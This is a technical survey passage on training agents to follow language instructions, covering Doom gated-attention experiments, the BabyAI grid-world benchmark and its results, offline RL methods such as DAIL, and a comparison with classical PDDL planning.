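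Chaplot and colleagues compared gated attention with concatenation for agents that act. They built rooms in the video game Doom, each with one correct object and four wrong ones, and gave the agent instructions such as "Go to the green torch". The agent saw only the screen, could turn left, turn right or move forward, and had 30 steps. It received a positive reward for reaching the correct object and a negative reward for reaching any other. The researchers trained the agents on 55 instructions and held back 15 that combined familiar words in new ways. The table gives success rates for agents trained by reinforcement learning, each over 100 episodes in new room layouts.

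| Where the objects are | Instructions | Concatenation | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a row in front of the agent | training | 100% | 100% |
| | new | 80% | 81% |
| Anywhere in view | training | 80% | 89% |
| | new | 54% | 75% |
| Anywhere in the room | training | 24% | 83% |
| | new | 12% | 73% |

The two networks were almost the same size, so extra capacity doesn't explain the gap. Concatenation was good enough when the agent could see every object from a fixed starting point, but when the objects could be anywhere in the room, the agent did little better than the 20% expected from picking one of the five at random. The way a network combines words with images can therefore determine whether an agent learns anything from the same reward.

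People could also partly interpret the gated-attention agent's 64 multipliers. One was high for instructions that mentioned armour, and another was high for those that mentioned pillars. None was high for every instruction that used the general word "object".

In the hardest setting, imitation learning reached at most 36% on the training instructions, well below reinforcement learning. Chaplot and colleagues attribute this to the need to explore. Their demonstrator read every object's position from the game and turned straight towards the right object, even when it was out of view. A learner that sees only the screen can't copy that. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because only the agents trained by reinforcement learning had an LSTM to remember what they had seen. One of these agents, looking for a short green torch, started with no objects in view, turned about 300 degrees, avoided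 a tall green torch and walked to the short one.

Long instructions raise a further difficulty, since one fixed summary has to hold every clause. An attention mechanism over words keeps the recurrent network's state $h_i$ after each word and computes a new weighted average at every step:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot h_j}},\qquad \bar h=\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

The vector $q$ represents what the agent currently needs to know. If $q$ comes from the agent's memory, the attention weights can move from the first clause of "go to the blue key, then go to the red ball" to the second once the agent has reached the key. Of BabyAI's two original agents, only the larger had attention over words.

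When the grammar is known in advance, designers can build it into the network. Bahdanau and colleagues did this for instructions such as "put a red circle above a blue square". Their network has a small module for each word and connects the modules to match the sentence's structure. The outputs of "red" and "circle" feed into "above", along with those of "blue" and "square". The agent then doesn't have to learn how the sentence fits together, but someone has to supply a parsed instruction. They also tested a version that read the instruction with an LSTM instead.

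### When reward is too rare

The button example was easy because a random press succeeds half the time. When an instruction has two clauses, the agent gets no reward for completing only one. If an untrained agent completes each clause by chance once in 100 attempts, and the two are independent, it completes both about once in 10,000 attempts. A third such clause would make that once in a million. All failed attempts have a return of zero. Comparing the return with what the agent expected doesn't help, because an agent that has never succeeded expects zero and gets zero.

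A curriculum, which starts with easier tasks, improves these odds. If the agent first practises one clause until it succeeds 90% of the time, it will complete both clauses by chance about once in 110 attempts. But some of BabyAI's results show that a badly chosen curriculum may not help.

Rare rewards also provide little information for learning to see. In 2017 Hermann and colleagues trained agents in a three-dimensional world where they saw only the pixels on the screen. In the first experiment, the agent stood in a room at equal distances from two objects and received a one-word instruction, one of 59 words for shapes, colours, patterns, shades and relative sizes. Picking the right object earned a reward of 1 and picking the wrong one earned −1. The episode ended after 300 steps if the agent had picked neither. The researchers trained 16 copies of each design with different randomly chosen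 settings and reported the average of the best five.

With reward alone, the agents learned nothing in millions of episodes. Hermann and colleagues then added four further training tasks, which share parts of the agent's network:

- predicting the next image from the current image and the action
- predicting the instruction word from the current image
- predicting rewards from past experience
- practising estimates of future return on past experience.

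Agents with all four learned fastest. The first two give an agent something to learn from at every step, even if it never picks up an object.

Reward prediction helps an agent learn more from scarce rewards. As Bahdanau and colleagues describe it, the agent replays the moments just before a non-zero reward and predicts whether that reward was positive. To predict this, the network has to detect whether the object in front of the agent matches the instruction, which is information the policy also needs. Bahdanau and colleagues added reward prediction to an agent that moved coloured blocks around a grid according to 990 different instructions. The addition made a large difference, and the agent reached a success rate of 99.9%.

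Predicting the instruction word helps an agent because it can connect words to objects without any reward. The object that the instruction names is always in the room, while the other object varies. Over many episodes, when the agent sees a banana, the instruction word is therefore "banana" more often than any other word. Hermann and colleagues' best agents may have learned some of what they knew about words from this co-occurrence.

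Reward alone may be enough in some settings, even though Hermann and colleagues' agents failed with it. Chaplot and colleagues' agents learned from pixels in the same year without extra prediction tasks, although they had shorter episodes and only three actions. Hermann and colleagues also combined words and images by concatenation, which failed in Chaplot and colleagues' hardest setting. Neither group tested whether gated attention would have let Hermann and colleagues' agents learn from reward alone.

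Further experiments suggest that agents spend much of their early training learning to see and move. Hermann and colleagues taught 20 new shape words, such as "banana" and "zebra", to three kinds of agent. Agents that already knew two other words learned the new ones considerably faster than untrained agents, and learning appeared to get faster still as vocabulary grew.

After training on some pairs of colour and shape, the agents could also follow instructions with pairs they had never encountered. Both objects in each test came from pairs not used in training, so the agent couldn't succeed by rejecting the familiar one. The agents learned this faster when every training instruction was a two-word phrase than when some were single words, perhaps because a phrase carries more information per episode. They applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes almost perfectly, and "lighter" and "darker"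 to new colours less accurately but better than chance.

Harder tasks needed a curriculum. Agents learned to pick up an object in the room with a given floor colour through four lessons with increasingly large layouts and vocabularies. Only agents that had solved one lesson could solve the next. Another agent learned three types of instruction at once: picking objects by colour, picking one object next to another, and picking an object in a particular room. It couldn't tell from its view alone which type of task it faced, so it had to use the instruction. The agent couldn't learn all three types when trained from scratch in two rooms joined by a corridor, but it succeeded after first learning them in a single room.

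### Instructions that are hard to tell apart

"Go to the red door" and "open the red door" both require the agent to walk to the door, and only the last action differs. By the argument from the two buttons, the agent should be slow to learn the difference from reward.

In *DAIL*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this problem task ambiguity. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded attempts and their rewards. They build on an existing algorithm, conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates $Q(x,a,c)$, the average return after taking action $a$ in situation $x$ under instruction $c$. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Xie and colleagues define two instructions as different in meaning if these values differ by at least a threshold $\delta$, on average, under a near-optimal policy, and as the same if the difference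 is at most $\delta/2$.

They demonstrated the problem in a small grid with ten possible goals. The instructions were bare numbers, each assigned at random to one of the goals. CQL did well with fewer than about 16 instructions, but its success rate fell steeply as the number grew towards 512, and doubling the size of the network didn't fix this. Much of the decline was probably due to a lack of data. From 16 instructions upwards, the dataset stayed at 1,024 recorded attempts, half of them successful, so with 512 instructions the agent had on average one success to learn from for each. Because the numbers were assigned at random, what it learned about one instruction couldn't help with another. Real sentences are easier to learn from because they share words, such as "red", that mean the same thing in each.

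DAIL makes two changes to CQL. First, it estimates the whole distribution of returns, as probabilities for 51 evenly spaced values, instead of only the average. For example, an action might always return 0.5 under one instruction but return 0 or 1 with equal probability under another. The distribution distinguishes these cases, although both average 0.5. Xie and colleagues also offer a proof that estimating distributions requires less data. However, it compares amounts of data that would be sufficient for each method, and these amounts contain constants for which the proof gives only upper bounds, so the experiments are better evidence.

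The second change is to train the network to match trajectories with instructions. It computes one vector for a trajectory and one for a sentence, and measures their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them. Training raises the similarity when the sentence is the one the agent was following and lowers it for sentences drawn at random from the collection. This directly trains the agent to represent "go to the red door" and "open the red door" differently.

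Xie and colleagues tested the method on a BabyAI level with nine rooms and four types of instruction: open, go to, pick up and put next to. The collection held 50,000 trajectories from BabyAI's scripted teacher, 50,000 from a trained agent and 25,000 from an agent acting at random. The trajectories covered about 60% of the possible instructions, and Xie and colleagues tested the method on both those instructions and the rest.

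| Method | Instructions in the collection | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 79.1% | 74.1% |
| CQL | 78.1% | 72.6% |
| CQL with return distributions | 82.2% | 75.1% |
| CQL with trajectory matching | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| DAIL (both) | 89.2% | 81.7% |

Each change helps, and combining them helps more. The gain was largest for "put next to", where success on new instructions rose from 27.6% with CQL to 49.1%. The comparison with behavioural cloning is less informative because that method had to imitate the random trajectories as well as the good ones. On human-written instructions for a simulated household, DAIL reached 56.8% on the validation set, compared with 52.0% for the best alternative.

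Xie and colleagues plotted the networks' internal representations of the instructions and found that plain CQL had mixed up going to a door with opening it, while DAIL had separated them. Some of the agents' knowledge of language came from a source other than reward. All the agents encoded their instructions with part of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, and Xie and colleagues kept that part fixed except for an added final layer.

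### Comparing action-trained representations with those of language models

An agent that starts with no knowledge of words can only arrange its word vectors according to the actions the words require. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) asked whether this arrangement resembles the one that language models learn from text. They used behavioural cloning to train agents in BabyAI on 108 instructions, which combined six opening phrases, including synonyms such as "go to" and "move towards", with three types of object and six colours. All the word vectors started out identical, so any differences between them had to come from learning to act. The agents succeeded in about 85% of the tasks that involved reaching or picking up an object and up to 95% of those that involved moving away from one.

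Each trained agent turns an instruction into a vector. For every instruction, Milano and Nolfi listed the 15 others with the most similar vectors, made the same list for another model, and calculated how much the lists overlapped. The agents' average overlap was 0.68 to 0.70 with the language models Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and 0.66 with BLIP, a model trained on images and text. It was much lower with CLIP, at 0.31, and with BERT, an older language model, at 0.35. Random vectors gave 0.13. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek overlapped with one another by 0.83 to 0.93. Milano and Nolfi conclude that language, vision and action lead to partly shared ways of organising meaning.

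For the single most similar instruction, the overlap drops to between 0.04 and 0.07 for the four best-matching models. This may be because two models agree on which $n$ instructions are closest to a given one but rank them within that group in unrelated ways. The expected overlap between their top $k$ would then be $k/n$, which is very close to the measured values when $n=21$.

| Length of list ($k$) | Measured overlap with DeepSeek | $k/21$ |
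|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

In this set, every instruction shares its opening phrase with 17 others and its colour with another 17. The agents and the language models may therefore agree on little more than grouping sentences by phrase or colour. That agreement is still greater than chance, and the agents learned the grouping without reading any text beyond their instructions. But in such a small artificial language, sentences that share words usually call for similar behaviour, so a model could reach this level of agreement by comparing words alone. Milano and Nolfi caution that similar geometry doesn't establish that the models understand the instructions in the same way.

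## BabyAI: a grid world for measuring how fast instructions are learned

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues built BabyAI to estimate how many lessons an agent would need from a human teacher to learn to follow instructions. A lesson could be a demonstration of a task or a judgment of one of the agent's attempts. The number of lessons would matter more than the computing time, because people are slow and expensive. BabyAI replaces the human teacher with a program, and its tasks are simple enough to run millions of times.

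### MiniGrid and Baby Language

BabyAI runs on MiniGrid, a simulator that the same group wrote because the existing grid worlds didn't suit a language whose parts can be combined. A tile holds at most one object, such as a wall, door, key, ball or box, in one of six colours. Keys unlock doors of their own colour. The step limit grows with the size of the world and the length of the instruction. A laptop can simulate over 3,000 steps per second.

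The instructions are in Baby Language, a small formally defined subset of English. Its grammar has four rules:

- A sentence is a single part, or two parts joined as "part, then part" or "part after you part".
- A part is one clause, or two clauses joined by "and".
- A clause is "go to" an object, "pick up" a movable object, "open" a door, or "put" a movable object "next to" another object.
- The description of an object has "the" or "a", an optional colour, a type (door, ball, box or key) and an optional location ("on your left", "on your right", "in front of you" or "behind you").

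One instruction in BossLevel, the hardest level, is "pick up the grey box behind you, then go to the grey key and ...". The part before "then" is a single clause, and the part after it is two clauses joined by "and". The description "a door" omits the optional colour and location.

This instruction leaves a good deal unsaid:

- It doesn't say which door to open, so any door will do.
- It doesn't mention that a door may be locked. In Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues' picture of this mission, one green door needs a green key.
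- It doesn't say where the grey key is, or whether the agent has to move other objects out of the way to reach it.
- It doesn't say that the agent has to put the box down before it can pick up a key.
- It doesn't say whether to visit the key or open the door first. If the agent opens a door on its way to the grey key, that counts.

The grammar allows $2.48 \times 10^{19}$ instructions. To see where this number comes from, count "no colour" and "no location" as options. There are then $2 \times 7 \times 4 \times 5 = 280$ descriptions, 70 of them for doors. This gives 280 "go to" clauses, 210 "pick up" clauses, 70 "open" clauses and $210 \times 280 = 58{,}800$ "put" clauses, or 59,360 in total. One or two clauses make about $3.52 \times 10^9$ parts, and two parts can be joined in two ways, so the number of sentences is about

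$$2 \times (3.52 \times 10^9)^2 \approx 2.48 \times 10^{19}$$

There are far fewer different tasks than sentences, about $3 \times 10^{18}$, because every sentence with "after" has an equivalent with "then", and swapping the clauses around "and" doesn't change the task. Over 96% of the sentences consist of four "put" clauses, because that kind of clause has two descriptions to vary. BossLevel's instructions can't be drawn evenly from the grammar, since most would then have four "put" tasks. A single one takes about 90 actions in the same kind of maze, and BossLevel's demonstrations average 84.

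### Levels, competencies and the bot

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues listed 13 skills, which they call competencies, and built 19 levels that each require some of them. Five competencies concern getting around: crossing a room, ignoring grey boxes, ignoring other irrelevant objects, navigating a maze of nine rooms, and moving obstacles out of the way. Two concern locked doors. In one, the instruction asks the agent to open the locked door, and in the other, the agent has to work out for itself that it needs a key. The other six are understanding each of the four verbs, location phrases and sequences of commands.

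The easiest level, GoToObj, requires only the ability to cross a room, while BossLevel requires all 13 competencies. Some pairs of levels differ in a single competency, so comparing them shows how much difficulty that competency adds. For example, GoToImpUnlock is the same as GoTo except that the agent may have to unlock a door that the instruction doesn't mention.

The scripted teacher, called the bot, can demonstrate every level or suggest the next action from any situation. It receives the instruction already parsed into a tree, and its programmers hard-coded the rules of the world. The bot keeps a stack of subgoals, with the current one on top. The six kinds of subgoal are open, close, pick up, drop, go next to something, and explore.

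When told to "open the red door", the bot starts with the subgoals of reaching and opening that door. If it hasn't seen the door, it adds an exploration subgoal to the top of the stack. If the door is locked, it adds the subgoals of finding and fetching the red key, which may require more exploration, and then returns to the door. The bot records every tile it has seen and uses only that information, so it doesn't walk straight to a key in an unexplored room.

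### The measure and the 2018 results

BabyAI counts a level as solved when the agent completes at least 99% of its missions within the step limit. Sample efficiency is the smallest number of lessons that achieves this:

$$k_{\min} = \min\{k : s(k) \ge 0.99\}$$

Here $s(k)$ is the average success rate after $k$ lessons. In imitation learning a lesson is a demonstration, and in reinforcement learning it is an episode, meaning one attempt at the task and its reward. A demonstration would be more work for a human teacher, who would have to do the task rather than just judge the result.

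For reinforcement learning, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained each agent ten times and recorded when its smoothed success rate crossed 99%. Imitation learning needs a separate training run for each number of demonstrations, and testing every number would take too much computation. They instead trained on sets of demonstrations that grew by about 15% at a time, then fitted a curve to the results to estimate how many demonstrations an agent needs to reach 99% success. The table gives the 99% intervals in thousands.

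| Level | Task | Demonstrations | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | go to the red ball among grey boxes | 8–12 | 16–17 |
| GoToRedBall | go to the red ball among varied objects | 50–62 | 261–334 |
| GoToLocal | go to a named object in one room | 148–193 | 903–1,114 |
| PickupLoc | pick up an object, with location phrases | 204–241 | 1,447–1,643 |
| PutNextLocal | put one object next to another in one room | 245–323 | 2,186–2,727 |
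| GoTo | go to a named object in a maze | 341–409 | 816–1,964 |

GoToLocal demonstrations average only five actions. Even if a person could give one every ten seconds, 148,000 of them would take over 400 hours and teach the agent only one verb. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that the number of demonstrations needed would have to fall at least a thousandfold before human teaching became realistic.

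The BabyAI paper also reports results for a larger network trained on each of the 19 levels with a million demonstrations. It solved 11 levels. The lowest success rates were 87.7% on SynthSeq, 87.2% on GoToImpUnlock and 77% on BossLevel.

The 99% threshold makes learning look slower than a lower threshold would. Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues retrained the 2018 network on GoToLocal for *BabyAI 1.1* (2020). It reached 80% after 10,000 demonstrations and 95% after 50,000, but was still below 98% after 100,000. Most of the demonstrations therefore go towards the last few percentage points. A strict threshold is reasonable for tasks this simple, though a person might accept a less reliable helper that learned much faster.

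### Choosing what to teach first

The GoTo level requires two skills that an agent can learn separately in simpler levels. In GoToLocal, the agent learns to find a named object among others in one room, and in GoToObjMaze it learns to search a maze that contains a single object. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues tested whether training on either level first would reduce the number of demonstrations needed to learn GoTo.

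| Earlier training | Demonstrations then needed for GoTo (thousands) |
|---|---|
| none | 341–409 |
| GoToLocal | 183–216 |
| GoToObjMaze | 444–602 |
| both | 173–216 |

Practising only in the maze made the agent slower to learn GoTo. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues found this counter-intuitive and offered no explanation. The agent may have learned to ignore its instruction, since the maze never contained more than one object to go to, and then had to unlearn this in GoTo.

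Training on GoToLocal before GoTo hardly changes the total number of demonstrations needed, but it greatly reduces the teacher's work. Solving GoToLocal takes 148,000 to 193,000 demonstrations, about as many as it saves in GoTo, but these average five actions each, compared with 57 for GoTo. Agents trained on GoToLocal also needed only 71,000 to 89,000 demonstrations for PickupLoc, compared with over 200,000 for an untrained agent.

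A teacher can also choose demonstrations based on which missions the agent fails. In the interactive experiments, the agent began with 1,024 demonstrations and then attempted new missions. The bot demonstrated some of the missions the agent failed, enlarging the collection by about 19%, and a new agent was trained from scratch on the enlarged collection. After repeated rounds, 93,000 to 107,000 demonstrations were enough for GoToLocal. For GoToRedBallGrey, this method reduced the number needed from at least 8,400 to under 1,900. The method depends on detecting failures, which the verifier in BabyAI does without human help.

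The choice of demonstrator made a similar difference. Learners needed only 74,000 to 82,000 GoToLocal demonstrations when these came from an agent trained by reinforcement learning instead of the bot. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator and the learner having the same network architecture. The bot also remembers everything it has seen, which may lead it to act in ways that a small network can't reproduce. Training the demonstrator took about a million episodes, so using one doesn't reduce the total number of episodes needed.

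### BabyAI 1.1

In 2020, Hui and colleagues made three small changes to the 2018 agent. First, they removed the max pooling early in its visual layers. Max pooling replaces a small block of numbers with the largest one, so later layers could detect a red ball somewhere in the block but not its exact position, which the agent needs when it has to stand directly in front of the ball. Second, they added residual connections, which let information bypass the FiLM layers that combine the sentence with the view.

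The table shows the average number of episodes, in thousands, that each network needed to solve a level by reinforcement learning.

| Level | 2018 network | Early pooling removed | Residual connections added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 273 | 200 | 179 |
| GoToLocal | 1,311 | 381 | 437 |
| PickupLoc | 1,797 | 743 | 710 |
| PutNextLocal | 2,984 | 2,169 | 1,009 |
| GoTo | 1,601 | 454 | 813 |

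Removing the pooling helped most, and on its own it cut the number of episodes needed for GoToLocal and GoTo to less than a third. Residual connections halved the number for PutNextLocal but increased it for GoTo. Hui and colleagues kept them because of the PutNextLocal result, and describe the overall improvement as up to threefold.

The third change was to how the network reads each tile. In 2018 it received the codes for type, colour and door state as plain numbers, as if colour 4 were twice colour 2. In BabyAI 1.1 the network looks up a learned vector for each code and averages the three vectors. This made no clear difference to reinforcement learning, but imitation learning improved a lot when demonstrations were few. On GoTo, with 10,000 demonstrations, the success rate was 70.4% for the 2018 network, 76.3% with the first two changes and 96.1% with all three. On PutNextLocal, however,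 the new network succeeded less often than the 2018 network with 10,000 demonstrations (24.9% against 39.1%), although it was ahead with 100,000 demonstrations.

With a million demonstrations, the new agent solved 15 of the 19 levels. The table compares the hardest ones.

| Level | Average demonstration | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | 82 actions | 98.4% | 100% |
| PutNext | 90 actions | 98.8% | 99.6% |
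| GoToSeq | 73 actions | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| SynthSeq | 82 actions | 87.7% | 93.9% |
| GoToImpUnlock | 110 actions | 87.2% | 84.0% |
| BossLevel | 84 actions | 77% | 90.4% |

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues presented the 2018 results as strong evidence that current deep learning methods needed too much data to learn a language with combinable parts. But they tested only one basic network design, and it needed extra data partly because of a pooling layer and an awkward way of numbering colours. Learning GoToRedBall by imitation took at least 50,000 demonstrations in 2018 but only 5,000 with the 2020 network. A claim about deep learning in general would have to hold for other reasonable designs, and the amount of data needed changed by up to a factor of ten when the same group adjusted its network.

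Their practical conclusion held up better. A tenfold improvement on one easy level is far short of the thousandfold one they wanted, and the 2020 network still needed more than 10,000 demonstrations to learn to put one object next to another.

Success on GoToImpUnlock fell from 87.2% to 84.0%, but each score comes from a single training run and 512 test missions, so the drop could easily be chance. The new network succeeded in 100% of GoTo missions, which differ only in never requiring the agent to unlock a door, and in 100% of Unlock missions, where the instruction tells it to open the locked door. The remaining difficulty is inferring that the missing object must be behind a locked door and going to look for the key. GoToImpUnlock missions are also the longest, so some of the difficulty may come from having more to remember.

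Performance depends on the training objective as well as the architecture. *Improving Long-Horizon Imitation Through Instruction Prediction* (2023) trained a transformer on a version of BossLevel in which the agent sees the whole grid. With 50,000 demonstrations, the model completed 41.4% of new missions when trained only to imitate them and 73.4% when also trained to predict instructions. With 12,500 demonstrations, the extra task made almost no difference. Each figure comes from a single run.

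### Criticisms

Baby Language has a vocabulary of 31 words. People use many more, rely on shared knowledge, and often speak ambiguously. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues chose an artificial language to control exactly what each instruction means and to generate unlimited data. It also lets a program check every attempt. When an agent fails, the cause can't be an unclear instruction or an annotator's mistake.

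BabyAI uses a grid world because measuring sample efficiency takes many training runs. Even in this simple world, the main experiments used 20 to 50 graphics processors for two weeks, and the preliminary experiments took at least as much computing. A realistic three-dimensional world would have needed far more.

These are good reasons for a platform that measures learning speed, but they limit what its results show about language. If a network needs 150,000 demonstrations to learn "go to" with a handful of nouns and colours, there is little reason to expect it to learn ordinary speech from fewer. But a high score doesn't show that the method would cope with ordinary speech.

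The agent's view is artificial too, since each tile comes labelled with its type and colour. Hui and colleagues tried giving the agent a small picture of each tile instead. At first it failed to learn the two hardest of the six levels they tested, but after they halved the learning rate, it needed about as many episodes as with symbols. They kept the symbols because the pictures slowed training and added little of what makes real vision hard, such as changing light, different viewpoints and objects that hide one another. *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that symbols may also be an advantage when the aim is to study reasoning separately from vision.

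The same paper also criticizes BabyAI for not separating training instructions from test instructions. Researchers usually create test missions by changing the random seed, which gives new mazes but may repeat instructions from training. A score of 99% is therefore weak evidence that the agent can follow a combination of words it has never been given.

*LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani et al., 2025) left out three of the original BabyAI levels because their generators can produce missions with no solution. Even a perfect agent would score below 100% on such levels.

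### Other test environments

LOReL, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, includes instructions in people's own words. *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used it to test agents that learn from demonstrations. When the agents received object positions directly, the best method succeeded 62% of the time on instructions from training and 52% on instructions written by people. A plain transformer dropped from 50% to 34%. BabyAI can't measure this kind of drop because its instructions never use unexpected phrasing.

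Xie and colleagues also tested their method in ALFRED, a simulated household that combines human-written instructions with three-dimensional scenes. ALFRED is closer than BabyAI to what a domestic robot would face, but an agent's failures are harder to interpret. Malek and colleagues note that an agent that doesn't recognise an object can appear to have planned badly.

*Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) describes Crafter, an open-world environment, as a survival game inspired by Minecraft in which agents gather resources, make tools and avoid dangers. Agents are scored on how many of 22 achievements they unlock. Crafter gives no instructions, but *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an instruction-following version of the related game Craftax, with written goals and a reward of 1 when the agent achieves the selected goal. As in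 BabyAI, progress towards the goal earns no reward, but the agent has many more rules to discover.

### Current uses

Researchers still use BabyAI regularly, though often for purposes other than measuring how fast agents learn instructions. Malek and colleagues turned it into a planning test for language models by describing the whole grid in text. Language models already do well on many of BabyAI's ordinary missions. *From Trajectories to Instructions* (2026) used seven BabyAI environments to study how agents adapt to new tasks through language.

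Other researchers have also studied how fast agents learn instructions, but they usually start from networks already trained on text. Chen and colleagues used only 1,000 demonstrations to train an agent on GoToSeq, where it has to visit objects in a given order. It succeeded 63.9% of the time. The agent used language embeddings from a pretrained model, so part of its knowledge of words did not come from the demonstrations.

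*PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on 18 levels at once, giving them text descriptions of the view and ready-made actions such as going to a particular ball. On SynthLoc, where instructions include location phrases, an agent guided by a language model earned an average return of 0.96, and one without it earned zero. Xiong and colleagues concluded that the language model was necessary there, because random exploration never teaches the agent what the location phrases mean. That can only be true for their training method and budget of about 100,000 steps, since the 2018 network started with no knowledge of words and reached 97.9% on SynthLoc by imitation. On GoToImpUnlock, all of their agents stayed near zero.

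Hui and colleagues' 90.4% on BossLevel may still be the best result for a network trained from scratch. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) reports 75% for Gato, a single network trained on hundreds of control tasks. The agent in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024) earned an average return of 0.52 on BossLevel, compared with 0.94 for the expert it imitated. If its successes were about as quick as the expert's, it completed roughly 55% of missions. Both networks were also trained on many other kinds of task, so neither result shows how well a specialised network could now do.

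*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente et al., 2026) made that experiment easier to run by releasing 170 BabyAI datasets in a standard format, each with 1,000 demonstrations by the bot. Every level comes in two versions, one with the agent's usual view and one with the whole grid, so researchers can measure how much of the difficulty comes from not seeing everything. The datasets include the random seeds and software versions needed to reproduce them exactly, and the scripts are public for anyone who needs more data.

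A patient person could provide about a thousand demonstrations, whereas the 2018 agents received a million for each level. With 5,000 demonstrations, the 2020 network succeeded in 84% of GoToLocal missions but only 12.5% of PutNextLocal missions.

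## Planning with known predicates, and what changes when they are unknown

A classical planner starts with rules that someone has written down, such as that a red key opens a red door. It finds a way to reach the goal by searching through the consequences of possible actions, and it needs no training.

### The parts of a planning problem

Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025), in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, define a planning problem by its predicates, action schemas, objects, initial state and goal. A predicate is a named property or relation, such as holding(k). Replacing k with an object gives an atom, such as holding(red key), which is true or false at any moment. A state is the set of atoms that are true, and every other atom counts as false. The goal is also a set of atoms, and any state that contains all of them is a goal state. The goal's satisfaction set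 therefore contains every trajectory that reaches a goal state.

An action schema says when an action is possible and what it changes. It lists the atoms that must be true beforehand (the preconditions), the atoms that the action makes true and the atoms that it makes false. If an action $a$ is possible in state $s$, the next state, in the notation of *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026), is

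$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{Del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{Add}(a)$$

Anything not listed in the action's description stays as it was. This way of describing actions is known as STRIPS, and planners usually read it in a file format called PDDL. The predicates and schemas go into a domain file, which applies to every maze. The objects, initial state and goal go into a problem file, which describes one maze and one task.

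### Planning the locked-door mission

The red-door mission fits this format if each room counts as a single place. Suppose room A contains the agent, a ball and the locked red door, and room B contains the red key. Three schemas are enough for this mission.

| Schema | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| move(x, y) | at(x), connected(x, y) | at(y) | at(x) |
| pick-up(o, x) | at(x), in(o, x), hand-empty | holding(o) | in(o, x), hand-empty |
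| unlock(d, k, x) | at(x), door-in(d, x), locked(d), holding(k), fits(k, d) | open(d) | locked(d) |

The initial state contains at(A), in(ball, A), in(key, B), hand-empty and locked(door). It also contains facts that never change: the rooms are connected in both directions, the door is in room A, and the key fits the door. The goal is open(door).

Breadth-first search looks at every state the agent can reach with one action, then with two, and so on, skipping states it has already found:

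1. The agent can move to B or pick up the ball. It can't unlock the door, because it isn't holding the key.
2. If it went to B, it can now pick up the key. If it took the ball, it can only carry the ball to B.
3. With the key, it can return to A. With the ball, it is stuck, because its hand isn't empty and there is no schema for dropping things.
4. Back in A with the key, it can unlock the door, which makes open(door) true.

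The plan is move(A, B), pick-up(key, B), move(B, A), unlock(door, key, A). Every plan has to include fetching the key, because holding(k) is a precondition of unlocking.

Breadth-first search checks all shorter sequences before longer ones, so no plan has fewer actions than the one it found. If the goal were impossible, the search would run out of new states, proving that no plan exists. Reinforcement learning offers neither guarantee. When an agent never succeeds, the task may be impossible or the agent may not have trained for long enough.

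These guarantees hold in the world only if the model is correct, though. If its author forgot the condition fits(k, d), the planner might send the agent to the door with a blue key. The plan also leaves out low-level actions. It has four steps, whereas BabyAI's bot needs about 82 actions for missions like this one, so something else has to turn each "move" into individual turns and steps.

Search needs far more computation as problems grow, since $n$ atoms allow up to $2^n$ states. Planners avoid visiting most of them by estimating how far each state is from the goal. Geffner (2021) points out in *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan* that a planner can compute these estimates from schemas but not from a bare list of states and transitions.

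### What a BabyAI agent has to do without

Geffner describes MiniGrid as similar to a classical planning problem with the predicates, schemas and goal language missing. The agent also can't see the whole grid.

The tile codes are roughly equivalent to some of the predicates, namely key(x), red(x) and locked(x). But no code specifies which key fits which door, and the agent has no schema for "toggle" that lists the right key as a precondition. The agent also gets its goal as the words "open the red door" instead of the atom open(door).

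Even a planner with the right schemas would have trouble if it could see only part of its environment. *ViPlan* (2025), a benchmark for planning from images, notes that classical planning assumes the symbolic state is given. If the planner doesn't know which room the key is in, the initial state has no atom for the key's location, and the search above never gets past the first few states. One remedy is to explore and then plan again, which is roughly what BabyAI's bot does.

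A planner also has to start a new search for each maze, while BabyAI's training produces one policy that should respond correctly to any instruction in any maze without searching.

| | Classical planner | BabyAI agent trained by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates | given | not given, though tile codes help |
| Effects of actions | given as schemas | found by trial and error |
| Goal | given as a set of atoms | given as a sentence whose meaning must be learned |
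| Initial state | given in full | mostly out of view |
| Product | a plan for one problem | one policy for all missions |
| Main cost | a search for every problem | training, often with over a million attempts |

### General policies

A general policy can also be written in a formal language. Geffner uses rules of the form $C \mapsto E$, where $C$ is a condition on some features of the state and $E$ says how those features should change. The agent may take any action that produces the change. For the locked door, let $H$ mean that the agent is holding the key, $O$ that the door is open, $k$ the walking distance to the key and $d$ the walking distance to the door. Four rules are enough:

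$$\begin{aligned}
\{\neg H,\ k>0\} &\mapsto \{k\!\downarrow,\ d?\} && \text{go to the key}\\
\{\neg H,\ k=0\} &\mapsto \{H\} && \text{pick it up}\\
\{H,\ d>0\} &\mapsto \{d\!\downarrow\} && \text{go to the door}\\
\{H,\ d=0,\ \neg O\} &\mapsto \{O\} && \text{unlock it}
\end{aligned}$$

The arrow means the number must go down, and the question mark means it may change in any way. These rules work in a maze of any size, as long as the agent starts with an empty hand and the key isn't behind another locked door.

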